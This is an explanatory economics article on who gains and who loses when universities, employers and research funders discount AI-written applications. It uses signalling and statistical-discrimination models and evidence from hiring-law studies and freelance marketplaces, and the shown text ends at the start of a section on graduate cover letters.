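# Who gains and who loses when selectors discount AI-written applications

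## What written applications were for, and what AI changed

Universities, employers and research funders usually have more applicants than places. They have long chosen partly by reading admissions essays, cover letters and research proposals. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can now write these texts in seconds at almost no cost. Many selectors have responded by trusting the texts less. Some run them through detection software, some mark down whatever reads as machine-written, and others rely more on test scores, interviews or recommendations. Each response moves places, jobs and money from some applicants to others, and it isn't obvious in advance who gains and who loses.

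A gatekeeper is the person or body that decides who is admitted, hired or funded. A signal is anything in an application that the gatekeeper uses to infer a quality nobody can see directly, and its informativeness is how well it predicts that quality. To discount a signal is to give it less weight in the decision than before.

### The three settings

A university that asks for an essay already has the applicant's grades and often their test scores. The essay should add what those leave out: how the applicant thinks when nobody has set the question, why they want this subject or college, whether they would suit it, and how much effort they will make. It is also a small sample of the work they would do there, since students in many subjects spend much of their degree writing.

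A cover letter is a poorer sample of a candidate's work, because few jobs consist of writing letters. Judd Kessler, an economist at the Wharton business school, argues in a column for Knowledge at Wharton that it used to show a candidate's quality and interest. Strong candidates could more easily produce an impressive letter, and a letter that tied the candidate's background to the posting came from someone who wanted that job enough to spend hours applying for it.

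A grant proposal is partly a signal about the applicant and partly the plan to be funded. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the EU, expects applicants for its senior grants to show that a project is ground-breaking, ambitious and feasible (ERC, 2026). A panel can't judge any of that without reading the plan. An employer could drop cover letters and still have CVs to assess. A funder can ignore how polished a proposal is, but it still has to assess the content.

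### Why a costly text is informative

Every applicant wants to look good, so a gatekeeper needs a reason to believe what applicants choose to present. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence argued that a signal separates good applicants from bad ones only if it costs the good ones less, counting time and tedium as well as money. If it costs everyone the same, everyone makes the same choice. Spence wrote mainly about education as a signal to employers, but he thought the reasoning extended to admissions, and his numerical example is easy to adapt to letters.

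Suppose a client wants a freelancer for a small job that is worth $200 to the client if a strong worker does it and $100 if a weak one does. One applicant in five is strong, but the client can't tell which. The client pays $200 to anyone who sends a good proposal, one that engages with the details of the job, and $100 to anyone who doesn't. Writing a good proposal takes time and trouble worth $75 to a strong worker and $150 to a weak one, who first has to work out what the job involves. Strong workers write the proposal because it leaves them with $125 instead of $100. Weak workers don't, because it would leave them with only $50. Every good proposal then comes from a strong worker, so the client pays each worker what their work is worth, even though the proposal itself adds nothing to the job.

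If an LLM cuts the cost of writing to a tenth, a good proposal costs strong workers $7.50 and weak workers $15. Spence's condition then fails, even though the strong still pay half as much, because spending $15 to earn an extra $100 is worthwhile for weak workers too, and everybody sends a good proposal. The client soon notices that only a fifth of applicants are strong and cuts the pay to an applicant's average worth, $120. Strong workers now clear $112.50, down from $125, while weak workers clear $105, up from $100. Everyone keeps writing because the client assumes that anyone without a proposal is weak. Spence also described this outcome, in which a requirement that everyone meets and that conveys nothing can persist indefinitely.

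The client could in principle separate strong workers from weak ones again by demanding a proposal ten times as laborious, which would cost weak workers $150 even with an LLM. But such a proposal may not exist, because a letter can't get much better once it answers every line of the posting in clean prose, and an LLM lets everyone write that letter. This is why Spence called the difference in cost between strong and weak workers necessary but not sufficient. The signal must also come in amounts that strong workers will pay for and weak workers won't.

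A letter that takes an hour to write can also signal interest. Keen and indifferent applicants give up about as much by spending that hour, but the keen applicant gains more from getting this particular job, so the effort is more worthwhile for them. When a letter takes a minute, the indifferent applicant sends one too. Kessler contrasts this with having coffee for an hour with someone who works at the firm, which still takes time the applicant can't spend on anything else.

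If the client stops using proposals and pays everyone $120, both kinds of worker save the cost of writing and end up slightly better off than when everyone sent AI-written proposals. Strong workers still get less than their old $125. In this example, they lost out because AI made proposals easy to write. Discounting the proposals did them no further harm, because the proposals no longer carried any information. If proposals still carried some information, ignoring them would hurt strong workers.

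If half the applicants were strong, pay without any proposals would be $150, and even the strong workers would have preferred that to a market with costly proposals.

The example shows how writing could stop being informative, but not how far this has happened. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, and Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, have tested this with data from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short contracts.

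### More applications to read

The effort of writing also deterred people who didn't much want the job or who thought their chances were poor. With less effort required, one would expect more applicants, and selectors do have more.

In hiring, the recruiting-software firm Ashby counted 291 applications per hire in its data to March 2026. Perry's *Recruiter Productivity* (2026) compares this with roughly 100 in early 2021, though the report's chart starts at 121. In research funding, the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships drew 21,627 applications in 2026 (Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications*, 2026), up from 10,360 two years earlier (Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals*, 2025). The ERC's grants for early-career researchers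 attracted 7,710 applications in the latest round, 60% more than a year before (Daily Baltic, *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%*, 2026).

AI probably explains some of this increase, but none of these figures isolates its share. Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026) lists both chatbots and new job-site features for applying in a few clicks as reasons for the flood of applications. The president of the European Commission credited the fellowship record to Europe's appeal to researchers. The ERC had just extended eligibility for its early-career grants from seven to ten years after the doctorate, which alone brought in thousands of newly eligible researchers, although the ERC's president also pointed to language models. Salmon's *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (2026) notes that tighter finances in Britain have pushed researchers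 and institutions to pursue certain grants harder.

The workload matters more to selectors than its cause. If the number of applications triples and the staff stays the same, each application gets a third of the reading time, and a hurried reader learns less even from an application that still contains useful information.

### Written applications were never neutral

Even before AI, the best applicants did not always write the best texts. Spence's logic holds only if abler applicants find it easier to write well, but that ease always depended on other things too. Families with money hired admissions coaches and essay editors. Job seekers who could afford it paid firms to write their CVs and letters. Many universities give grant applicants seminars, training sessions and support staff, as *The MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes, while a researcher at a poorer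 institution may write alone. Non-native writers could spend longer on a text and still end up with clumsier sentences.

Spence mentioned in a footnote that signalling costs might differ between groups and called this an important possibility. In the freelance example, suppose a good proposal costs a strong worker $150 because English is their second language, the same as it costs a weak worker who is a native speaker. Like the weak worker, this one sends nothing, and the client, who can't see why, pays about $100 for work worth $200. When an LLM cuts the cost to $15, the worker sends a proposal and clears $105. If the client then stops asking for proposals, the worker gets $120. This worker gains at each step, while a strong worker who is a native speaker ends up with less than before LLMs.

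Discounting written materials can remove an unfairness or create one, depending largely on how the gatekeeper does it. An LLM gives non-native writers, for almost nothing, the editing that richer applicants used to buy. If a gatekeeper ignores polish in everyone's text, both groups lose that advantage. But if the gatekeeper penalises only polish that looks artificial, applicants who used a chatbot lose it while those with a human editor keep it, because an editor leaves no machine-like traces.

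Selectors who give less weight to prose must also give more weight to something else. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare a researcher who wants to study AI-driven news in a small language but has no dataset or partner organisation yet with one who studies a widely used English-language system and already has preliminary results. A panel can reasonably call the second project more feasible. If panels keep doing so, the small language will stay poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. A panel that rewards readiness instead of eloquence replaces one advantage with another that may be no more closely tied to the quality of the research question.

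### Losses by ability and losses by group

People who argue about whether discounting is fair are often arguing about two different questions. Some are asking whether abler applicants lose to less able ones, while others are asking whether disadvantaged groups, such as non-native writers or applicants from poorer families, lose to advantaged ones. These questions can have opposite answers.

In the freelance example, a client who drops the proposal is worse at recognising strong workers than before LLMs, which is a loss by the first standard. But strong non-native writers, whom clients used to mistake for weak workers, gain, and the gap between native and non-native writers of equal ability closes.

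Spence also worked out the opposite case, in which two groups, men and women in his version, have the same abilities and the same costs of signalling. But the employer judges each applicant by experience with earlier applicants of the same sex, so it can end up consistently requiring a stronger signal from one group than from the other. With Spence's illustrative thresholds and the dollar amounts from the freelance example, able men would net $145 and able women $105. The employer still identifies every able worker in both groups, so none of them loses out to someone less able, but able women pay far more to prove the same ability. A present-day equivalent might be an admissions reader who accepts fluent prose from one kind of applicant and asks for further proof from another.

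Evidence on one question therefore can't settle the other, so a gatekeeper who cares about both has to measure both. Galdin and Silbert sort freelancers by estimated ability, which bears on the first question. The rate at which detection software wrongly flags non-native writers bears on the second.

### What a gatekeeper can do

Most gatekeepers who have lost faith in the text combine several of these responses:

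- Detect. The gatekeeper runs texts through an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether a person or an LLM wrote them, and then rejects or queries what it flags.
- Mark down on suspicion. Readers trust their own ear and give lower scores to whatever sounds machine-written. This takes no software and no policy, so it can happen in places where nobody ever decided on it.
- Turn to credentials, meaning test scores, grades, degrees and the names of institutions, which applicants earned before they sat down to write.
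- Turn to referrals and personal contacts. Kessler's argument for recommendations is that it doesn't matter whether an AI drafted the letter, as long as a former employer stands behind it.
- Watch the applicant perform, in an interview, a supervised test or a spell of paid work. Galdin suggests, in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, that a client could hire someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest.
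- Limit applications, for instance by capping how many each university may submit or by making unsuccessful applicants wait, so that reviewers have time for the ones that remain.

UKRI, the UK's national research funder, said in September 2026 that it would work with research organisations to limit demand where it expects many applications, and would interview applicants for higher-risk awards. It is also testing whether its own staff can reject some proposals before expert review, and plans to compare an AI's conclusions about past applications with the reviewers' actual decisions.

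Spence's model helps to explain a weakness in the first two responses. An employer in the model corrects a wrong belief by hiring people and seeing how they do. If the belief keeps the employer from hiring a group at all, the employer gets no such evidence, and the belief can last however wrong it is. Similarly, a selector who rejects everyone suspected of using AI never finds out how those applicants would have done.

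## How to work out who gains and loses when one signal is discounted

When a gatekeeper discounts a letter, who gains depends on both the letter and what the gatekeeper relies on instead. Economists have a simple model for working this out, which they developed to study discrimination.

### The weighting formula

Edmund Phelps proposed the model in 1972, and Aigner and Cain clarified and criticised it in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977). In the model, an employer wants to know an applicant's ability but sees only a test score, which equals ability plus random error. The best estimate lies between the score and the average ability of the applicant's group. The more reliable the test, the closer the estimate should be to the score. If the test is mostly noise, a high score is mostly luck, so the employer should assume that the applicant is close to the group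 average. Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for judging a person partly by their group's average because information about that person is imperfect.

With several signals, each one gets weight in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. The group average, or prior, has a precision too: one divided by the variance of ability within the group. For a letter and a credential, the formula is:

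estimate = (prior precision × group average + letter precision × letter + credential precision × credential) ÷ (sum of the three precisions)

This assumes that ability and errors follow bell curves and that the errors are independent, so an applicant whose letter overstates their ability is no more likely to have a credential that overstates it.

### Two applicants

Suppose the prior has a precision of 1, the letter 2 and grades 1. Scores are in standard deviations of ability, with the average applicant at 0. Applicant A has an excellent letter (+2) and slightly weak grades (−0.5). Applicant B has an average letter (0) and strong grades (+1.5). AI then makes good letters easy to produce, which cuts the letter's precision to 0.25.

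| | Weight on prior | Weight on letter | Weight on credential | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| After AI | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.67 |

A has gone from comfortably ahead to well behind, although the documents are the same. If A is as good as the letter suggested, the gatekeeper has lost a strong applicant but cannot know this.

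The gatekeeper also chooses less accurately. Before AI, the estimates captured 75% of the variation in ability among applicants, and afterwards they capture 56%. Ignoring the letters would lower this only to 50%, but keeping the old weights would lower it to 35%, because half the decision would rest on letters that are now mostly noise. So in this example, a gatekeeper who can't work out the right discount would do better to ignore the letters than to keep the old weights.

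If the gatekeeper expects the same of everyone, the heavier weight on the prior pulls all the estimates towards the middle but doesn't change the ranking. But suppose the gatekeeper expects graduates of little-known universities to be 0.5 worse than others. If two applicants had identical documents and only one of them came from a little-known university, the gatekeeper's estimates of them would differ by 0.125 before AI and 0.22 afterwards.

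Phelps treated this kind of gap as discrimination. Aigner and Cain disagreed, because if the groups differ by that much on average, treating equal scores equally would overrate the weaker group. They used the word only for cases where groups of equal average ability receive different average pay. But they showed that even when the gatekeeper knows the groups' true averages, an able member of the lower-average group will typically get a lower estimate than an equally able member of the other group, and that this difference grows when the gatekeeper has less information.

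### When richer applicants have had help

Suppose rich and poor applicants are equally able on average, but coaching adds a fixed bonus to the scores of rich applicants' letters. Aigner and Cain pointed out that a constant bias does no harm if the employer knows about it, since the employer can correct the scores. Coaching is a problem because a gatekeeper usually can't see who paid for it.

If only the letter contains a bonus for wealth, discounting the letter helps poor applicants a lot. But money also buys tutoring and places at better schools, so the credential probably contains one too. The table shows how far a rich applicant leads an equally able poor one.

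| Bonus in letter | Bonus in credential | Rich applicant's lead before discounting | Lead after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Poor applicants gain in the second case, even though the credential is as distorted as the letter, because only half the weight the letter loses goes to the credential. The other half goes to the prior, which gives neither group a bonus if the gatekeeper expects the same of rich and poor. If the gatekeeper expects less of poor applicants, the prior is distorted too. The general rule is to compare the bonus in the letter with the average bonus in whatever takes up its weight, counting more precise signals more heavily.

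By that rule, discounting widens the gap here only if the credential's bonus is more than twice the letter's. If the gatekeeper takes applicants from the top of a ranking, rich applicants gain once the credential's bonus is about 1.4 times the letter's. This break-even point is lower because estimates bunch together when the gatekeeper has less information, so the same lead puts a rich applicant ahead of more rivals.

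LLMs complicate this by shrinking the letter bonus. Suppose they eliminate it, while the credential still has a bonus of 1. The rich applicant's lead, which was 0.75 before AI, falls to 0.25 if the gatekeeper keeps the old weights and to 0.44 if the gatekeeper discounts the letter. Discounting therefore hurts the poor compared with keeping the old weights, but still leaves them better off than before AI. Continuing to trust letters helps the poor most, but it is also the least effective way to identify able applicants.

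### Applicants with little else to show

A group can lose even if nobody has coaching and the gatekeeper thinks equally well of everyone. Suppose half the applicants are newcomers who are as able as the established applicants, but whose credential has a precision of only 0.25, perhaps because their work history is short or the gatekeeper has never heard of their university. A programme admits the 12% of applicants with the highest estimates. While letters are informative, it admits about 12% of established applicants and 11% of newcomers. Once the letter's precision falls to 0.25, the programme admits 15% of established applicants and 9% of newcomers.

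Newcomers lose because the gatekeeper knows so little about them that nearly all of them look average, and a selective programme doesn't admit people who look average. If the programme admitted most of its applicants, newcomers would gain, since few of them would look bad enough to reject. Aigner and Cain described an extreme version of this, in which one group's test is perfect and the other's is worthless. They thought it more relevant to college admissions than to jobs. An employer who hires everyone at a wage that matches the estimate underpays strong newcomers but overpays weak ones, so the group does no worse on average. If a university rejects the weak newcomers, they gain nothing to offset what the strong ones lose by being underestimated.

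Cui and colleagues raise the same concern about Freelancer.com, where employers have turned from letters towards work histories that newcomers don't have.

A cautious selector might also mark newcomers down just because they are hard to judge. Aigner and Cain doubted that this could explain large differences in pay, partly because a big employer can spread the risk over many hires. A department that makes one appointment every few years can't do that.

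### Bans on asking about criminal records

American states and cities have removed some signals from hiring by law, so we can see what employers do without them. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal convictions on the application form. Supporters hoped this would help Black men in particular, because they are more likely to have a record. The formula suggests a risk that employers who can't see an applicant's record will rely on their beliefs about the applicant's group.

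Agan and Starr (2018) tested this in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the bans there. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctly Black name and one with a distinctly white name, and randomly gave some of the men a felony conviction. Employers that had never asked about records served as a comparison. Among employers that had asked, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the bans and 43% more after them.

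Doleac and Hansen (2020) explain where the gap came from in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*. After the ban, the callback rate for Black applicants was between the earlier rates for those with and without a record, so those without one lost. White applicants with a record gained most, because employers seemed to assume that white applicants didn't have one.

The effect is in the direction the model predicts, but its size may not be what the model predicts. Agan and Starr think the best explanation is that employers overestimated how much conviction rates differ by race. If they are right, competition had not weeded out employers with mistaken beliefs, as Aigner and Cain had assumed it would. Giving more weight to a mistaken prior also does more damage than giving more weight to an accurate one. US law prohibits employers from treating applicants differently by race based on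 a statistical generalisation, even a correct one.

Fictitious applicants can't take jobs, so the experiment couldn't show whether fewer Black men ended up in work. Doleac and Hansen studied this using the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households, for 2004 to 2014. Among men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, they compared changes in employment in places that adopted a ban with changes elsewhere. The bans cut employment by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%, for Black men, with no clear effect for white men. The harm was greater when unemployment was high. They explain that when applicants far outnumber jobs, employers can avoid a whole group and still fill their jobs. This is a concern for any selector whose application numbers have just tripled.

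This result is much less secure than the one on callbacks. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen had coded the laws. The estimate from the Current Population Survey barely changed, but the American Community Survey, which has a much larger sample, showed no significant effect. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the original data to 2019 and found no significant effect over the whole period. They reproduced the fall in employment among young Black men up to 2014, but traced it to laws that covered only state employees. Those laws appeared to cut employment by about ten percentage points, which is hard to believe when only about 2% of the sample had state jobs. Kaestner and Wang also warn that their data could miss a small effect, and that many employers may ignore the laws.

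The bans may not do much for people with records either. Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, studied a Texas medical centre that voluntarily dropped the question in 2014. Applicants with records were no more likely to receive a conditional offer afterwards. Weiss and colleagues suspect that managers relied on other criteria correlated with having a record. If so, the ranking changed little because those criteria carried much of the same information. The simple formula leaves out this possibility because it treats errors as independent.

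### Bans on credit checks

Some states have also banned employers from looking at applicants' credit reports. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that the bans reduced Black job-seekers' job-finding rate by 3 percentage points, even though Black Americans have worse credit on average and might have been expected to benefit. The bans came in at different times in different places and covered only some jobs, so Bartik and Nelson could compare workers who were covered with workers who weren't, according to an earlier version of the study quoted in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*.

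They attribute the result mainly to the quality of the other signals. By their estimate, the errors in screening tools such as interviews have a standard deviation about 60% higher for Black applicants than for white ones, so an interview is only about 39% as precise for Black applicants in the formula. Suppose a credit report has a precision of 1 for everyone, and an interview has a precision of 2 for white applicants and 0.78 for Black ones. Without the report, the share of the variation in ability that the employer can see falls from 75% to 67% for white applicants, but from 64% to 44% for Black applicants. Black applicants therefore needed the report more, even though it showed them in a worse light on average.

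Bartik and Nelson also found that involuntary separations among Black new hires rose by 4 percentage points, which supports their explanation. The rise suggests that employers were choosing less well. If employers had merely become more reluctant to hire Black applicants, one would expect those they did hire to be stronger and to keep their jobs longer.

A low average score hurts a group only if it is lower than employers had already assumed. Doleac and Hansen describe two studies of employers who added a signal, and both support this. When a national firm introduced personality tests, on which minority applicants tend to score lower, the racial mix of its hires didn't change and the people it hired were more productive. When employers required drug tests, Black employment rose by 7% to 30%, because applicants who didn't use drugs could prove it.

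Other research on credit checks is harder to reconcile. Shoag (2016), in *No More Credit Score*, found that employers asked for more education and experience once they lost access to credit reports. Residents of the areas with the worst credit gained, while Black workers and people under 22 did relatively worse. The losses among young people fit the newcomer example, since they have little education or experience to show. Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, found that the bans raised the job-finding rate by about 28% among unemployed people who had recently had trouble meeting their expenses. That is compatible with Bartik and Nelson, since the people a signal hurt most should gain when it is removed. But the 2017 version of the Friedberg study found no significant effect on minorities overall, which conflicts with Bartik and Nelson.

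Employers also may not pay much attention to credit reports. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* used tax records to follow people whose bankruptcy had just dropped off their report, and found no effect on their employment or earnings. This makes a large effect from a ban more surprising, but it doesn't refute Bartik and Nelson, because clearing one person's record leaves employers free to read everyone else's, whereas a ban changes what they can learn about all applicants.

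### How a ban differs from a signal that decays

A ban on a signal takes effect on a known date and reduces the signal's weight to zero. When letters instead become less informative, each selector has to notice the change and guess how much to discount them. Some will trust letters for too long, and others will ignore letters that still contain useful information.

The fact hidden by a ban also still exists. Employers in New Jersey could check for a record after the first interview, and those in New York City could check after a conditional offer. They therefore had a reason to avoid anyone who seemed likely to fail the check, since the interview would be wasted. But no later check shows how good an applicant's letter would have been without AI. The gatekeeper has to find other evidence of ability, and so has less reason to screen people out in advance and more reason to interview them.

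Employers were also unusually tempted to use race to guess who had a criminal record. Agan and Starr cite an estimate that 25% of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of everyone else. Ability to do a particular job or degree has no such obvious marker, so relying more on prior beliefs probably does less harm when letters become less informative than it did under these bans. This may not hold for selectors who try to guess who used AI and have a stereotype about who does.

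Finally, legislators who don't like the effects of a ban can repeal it, and employers get the old information back. Doleac and Hansen conclude that providing more information is often better than hiding it. A university can't get more information by trusting essays again, because the information is no longer in them. It needs a new signal, preferably one that works for applicants who are hard to judge by their grades and schools.

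## Testing whether written materials still predict ability

A gatekeeper can directly measure how much information applications have lost by scoring the texts and later checking whether the people who wrote better ones did better work. With old enough records, the gatekeeper can run the same check on applicants from before ChatGPT and compare the results. Galdin and Silbert did this for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, and most of their method would work elsewhere.

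### Scoring the text and following up the work

The data cover about 61,000 small jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. Each application consists of a price bid and a short written proposal. An LLM graded all the proposals from before ChatGPT and a large sample of the later ones on nine questions, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. Five questions concern tailoring, such as whether the worker has clearly read the job post and understands how complex the task is. The other four concern things a worker could reuse in every application: relevant skills, relevant experience, clear English and a professional tone. The tailoring questions count double, and a near-copy of another proposal by the same worker gets no points for them. On a small sample, the LLM's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

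The score measures something that an applicant could once produce only by working on that particular application. This choice is important because the easier alternative, training software on proposals that used to win, would have produced a score that depends on what employers used to reward.

The platform also recorded how long each worker took to apply after opening the job post. The average before ChatGPT was a minute and a half. When the same worker spent longer, the proposal usually scored higher, so the score was a reasonable guide to effort.

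Galdin and Silbert calculated how much an applicant would have to lower their bid to improve their chances of being hired as much as a good proposal would. They then checked whether the people employers hired finished the job with a five-star rating.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to employers of a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value to employers of a reputation score one standard deviation higher | $27.96 | $46.24 |
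| Rise in the chance of a five-star finish for each extra point on the 18-point proposal score | 1.6 percentage points | 0.3 percentage points |

Bids averaged about $149 before ChatGPT, so $26 was a lot. The last figure in the table is too small to distinguish from zero, and its margin of error rules out a link as strong as the old one. So employers in 2024 were still paying about $15 for tailoring that no longer seemed to predict good work. They may have been slow to adjust, or tailoring may still have reflected qualities that star ratings miss.

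Time spent on the application, however, predicted whether a worker would finish the job with a five-star rating almost as well as before. But spending more time no longer went with a higher-scoring proposal, and among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. Employers could therefore no longer identify diligent workers from their proposals.

### Only the selected have results

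This kind of check is inherently limited because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. Someone hired despite a poor letter usually had something else in their favour, so among the people hired, letters look less informative than they are. Galdin and Silbert accept that their estimates probably understate the link between letters and ability for this reason.

The understatement can be large. In the earlier example of the weighting formula, the letter was the most precise signal until AI cut its precision to an eighth. Before AI, the correlation between letter and ability was 0.82 among all applicants, but only 0.45 among the 12% with the highest estimates. After AI, the two correlations were 0.45 and 0.13. A university that looked only at its own students might conclude that essays had become worthless when they still carried some information. It would also need results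 for about 460 students to have an 80% chance of telling a correlation of 0.13 from zero, so a department that admits 30 people a year can't run this test alone.

### Testing readers on people whose ability is known

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, avoided the problem by recruiting writers whose backgrounds they already knew. In 2023 they had 343 people write pitches for a job or a start-up. Half the pitches were in a field where the writer had experience, and half were in one where the writer had none. Everyone first wrote without ChatGPT and could then use it to rewrite. About 800 people with experience of hiring or investing read eight pitches each. They knew which pitches ChatGPT might have improved, and estimated the chance that each writer was an expert.

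The headline result, that access to ChatGPT raised screening errors by 4% to 9%, depends on how one measures errors. The average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. The 4% to 9% comes from measuring errors on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to small errors, and from measuring how uncertain the readers were.

The counts behind these averages explain the difference. ChatGPT mainly made readers less sure. Without it, they were confident and right 22% of the time, meaning they put the chance in the top or bottom fifth of the scale and were on the correct side. This fell to 19% with ChatGPT, while the share of judgments that were confident and wrong fell from 17% to 16%.

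Readers had good reason to be unsure even without AI. Ignoring the pitches and always answering 50% would have given an average squared error of 0.25, lower than the readers' error in both conditions. Writers whom readers rated more than 80% likely to be experts were experts 54% of the time, compared with 44% for those rated 20% or less. The pitches contained some information, but readers trusted them far too much. Selectors who worry that AI has ruined the essay should check how well essays predicted ability before AI.

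The readers noticed that something was missing. They were willing to pay 6% to 9% more for a background check or market research when the writer could have used ChatGPT.

A university could run a version of this experiment with current students. It would ask strong and weak students to write application essays with and without AI, remove their names, and see whether admissions staff can tell from the essays which students get good marks. This would take weeks instead of years, and no rejected applicants would be missing from the results. But volunteers have less at stake than real applicants and may not try as hard.

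### How employers responded to an AI writing tool

Freelancer.com launched its AI writing tool on 19 April 2023 without warning. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Cui and colleagues used this rollout to study 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023 for jobs in web programming and internet marketing.

They measured tailoring more cheaply than Galdin and Silbert, by how much a letter's distinctive words overlap with the job post's. The measure ignores style and word order, but before the tool arrived, a letter one standard deviation more tailored had a 17% better chance of winning the job. A selector who can't afford LLM grading could therefore start with something similar.

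In the first of two comparisons, Cui and colleagues estimated the tool's effect on individual workers by comparing the change among those who had access with the change among those who didn't. Letters written with the tool were 1.3 standard deviations more tailored than they would otherwise have been. Workers who used to write generic letters improved most, which made good and bad writers look more alike. Access also seemed to raise a worker's chance of a callback (a private conversation with the employer) by about 5%, but this estimate doesn't hold under slightly different assumptions. The workers with access were already much more active on the platform, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier, so the two groups' outcomes might have diverged even without the tool.

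Across all applications, the link between tailoring and callbacks was 52% weaker after the launch than before it, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. This comparison has no group of unaffected employers, so GPT-4 and general publicity about AI could account for some of the fall. However, the drop came in the first month and lasted, which points to the tool.

The tool also hurt workers who didn't use it. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% in letters written with the tool and by 36% in other letters. Some of those other letters were probably written with ChatGPT, but some must have been the workers' own writing. Those workers got much less credit for their effort because employers couldn't tell their letters from AI-written ones.

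Employers who had hired on the platform in the previous three months cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, while other employers cut it by just over a quarter. Cui and colleagues suggest that experienced employers noticed the change sooner because they knew what applications used to look like. This is a reason to expect selectors at a university or company to discount the same letter by different amounts, unless someone tells them what to do.

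### Reputation and newcomers

The platform's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews, carried more weight as letters carried less. Its link with callbacks grew by 22%, but its link with job offers didn't change, so employers seem to have relied on reputation more when deciding whom to talk to, but not when choosing whom to hire from that group. In Galdin and Silbert's data, which run a year longer, the value of a good reputation rose by about two-thirds.

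Cui and colleagues didn't measure whether newcomers lost jobs because of this shift, but summary figures in Galdin and Silbert allow a rough check. Before ChatGPT, workers who had never won a job on the platform sent 13% of the applications and made up 8% of those that employers appear to have considered, judging by clicks and rankings. Afterwards they sent 21% and made up 15%. Newcomers were still underrepresented, but slightly less than before. They may still have lost out later, when employers chose whom to hire. It's reasonable to predict that the shift harmed newcomers, but nobody has yet shown this on the platform.

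### Simulating a market without letters

None of this shows whether abler workers lost jobs to less able ones, because the platform doesn't record ability. Galdin and Silbert estimated ability with a model built on Spence's idea that effort is easier for abler workers. When two workers had the same chance of winning a job and would earn the same from it, they inferred that the one who worked harder on the proposal was abler. They fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT and then simulated the same market with proposals that carry no information.

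In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fall by 5%. Able workers lose out partly because they tend to have higher costs, perhaps because they have better-paid work to turn down. Price matters more when proposals stop counting, and these workers can't cut their bids as far as others can. Able workers with the highest costs are 24% less likely to be hired, compared with 15% for those with the lowest costs.

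Employers get worse workers but pay them less, so they end up less than 1% better off, while workers as a group are 4% worse off. A gatekeeper that looks only at its own gains and losses might therefore see no reason to act, even though the people it selects have changed a good deal.

The size of these effects also depends on an estimate that the traits employers can see (reputation, country and how quickly someone applied) explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. If that is right, employers who can no longer rely on proposals have almost nothing to replace them with. But "ability" here means whatever the effort put into proposals reveals, so the 3% figure shows only that reputation is a poor substitute for that information. Reputation may still help employers judge who will do the job well, since it predicted five-star finishes in the same data both before and after ChatGPT.

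### Why the simulation and the rollout differ

The simulated market becomes noticeably less fair to able workers. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished project, but this conflicts with the simulation less than it seems to.

There is almost no conflict on hiring. The simulated share of jobs filled falls only from 40.9% to 40.2%, which would be hard to spot in a few months of real data. Total hiring can stay the same while different people get the jobs, but the rollout study did not measure ability, so it could not detect such a change.

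The wage results are harder to reconcile, since a 5% fall should be visible. One reason is that the simulation removes all the information from proposals, whereas after the real launch tailoring kept about half its link with callbacks. Another is that simulated employers can't look for new evidence, while real ones could talk to more applicants or study their work histories. The simulation also starts from a market without ChatGPT, while the rollout study begins in January 2023, when ChatGPT was already seven weeks old and employers had begun to discount proposals. Finally, five months may be too short for workers to change what they charge.

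The average winning bid fell from $113 to $108 over the longer period that Galdin and Silbert cover. This drop is close to the simulated one, but it could have other causes, such as AI making the coding itself cheaper.

The simulation is better for working out who would lose if letters became worthless and nothing replaced them, while the rollout is better for predicting what selectors will do in the first few months. A university that plans to drop its essay without replacing it is closer to the case in the simulation.

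### Cover letters for graduate jobs

*Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026), accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics*, covers application letters to large companies, which are very different from proposals that take ninety seconds to write. In spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities each wrote a letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT and got a short lesson in prompting it. Each letter was graded by two recruiters from the company it was written for, who didn't know about the experiment.

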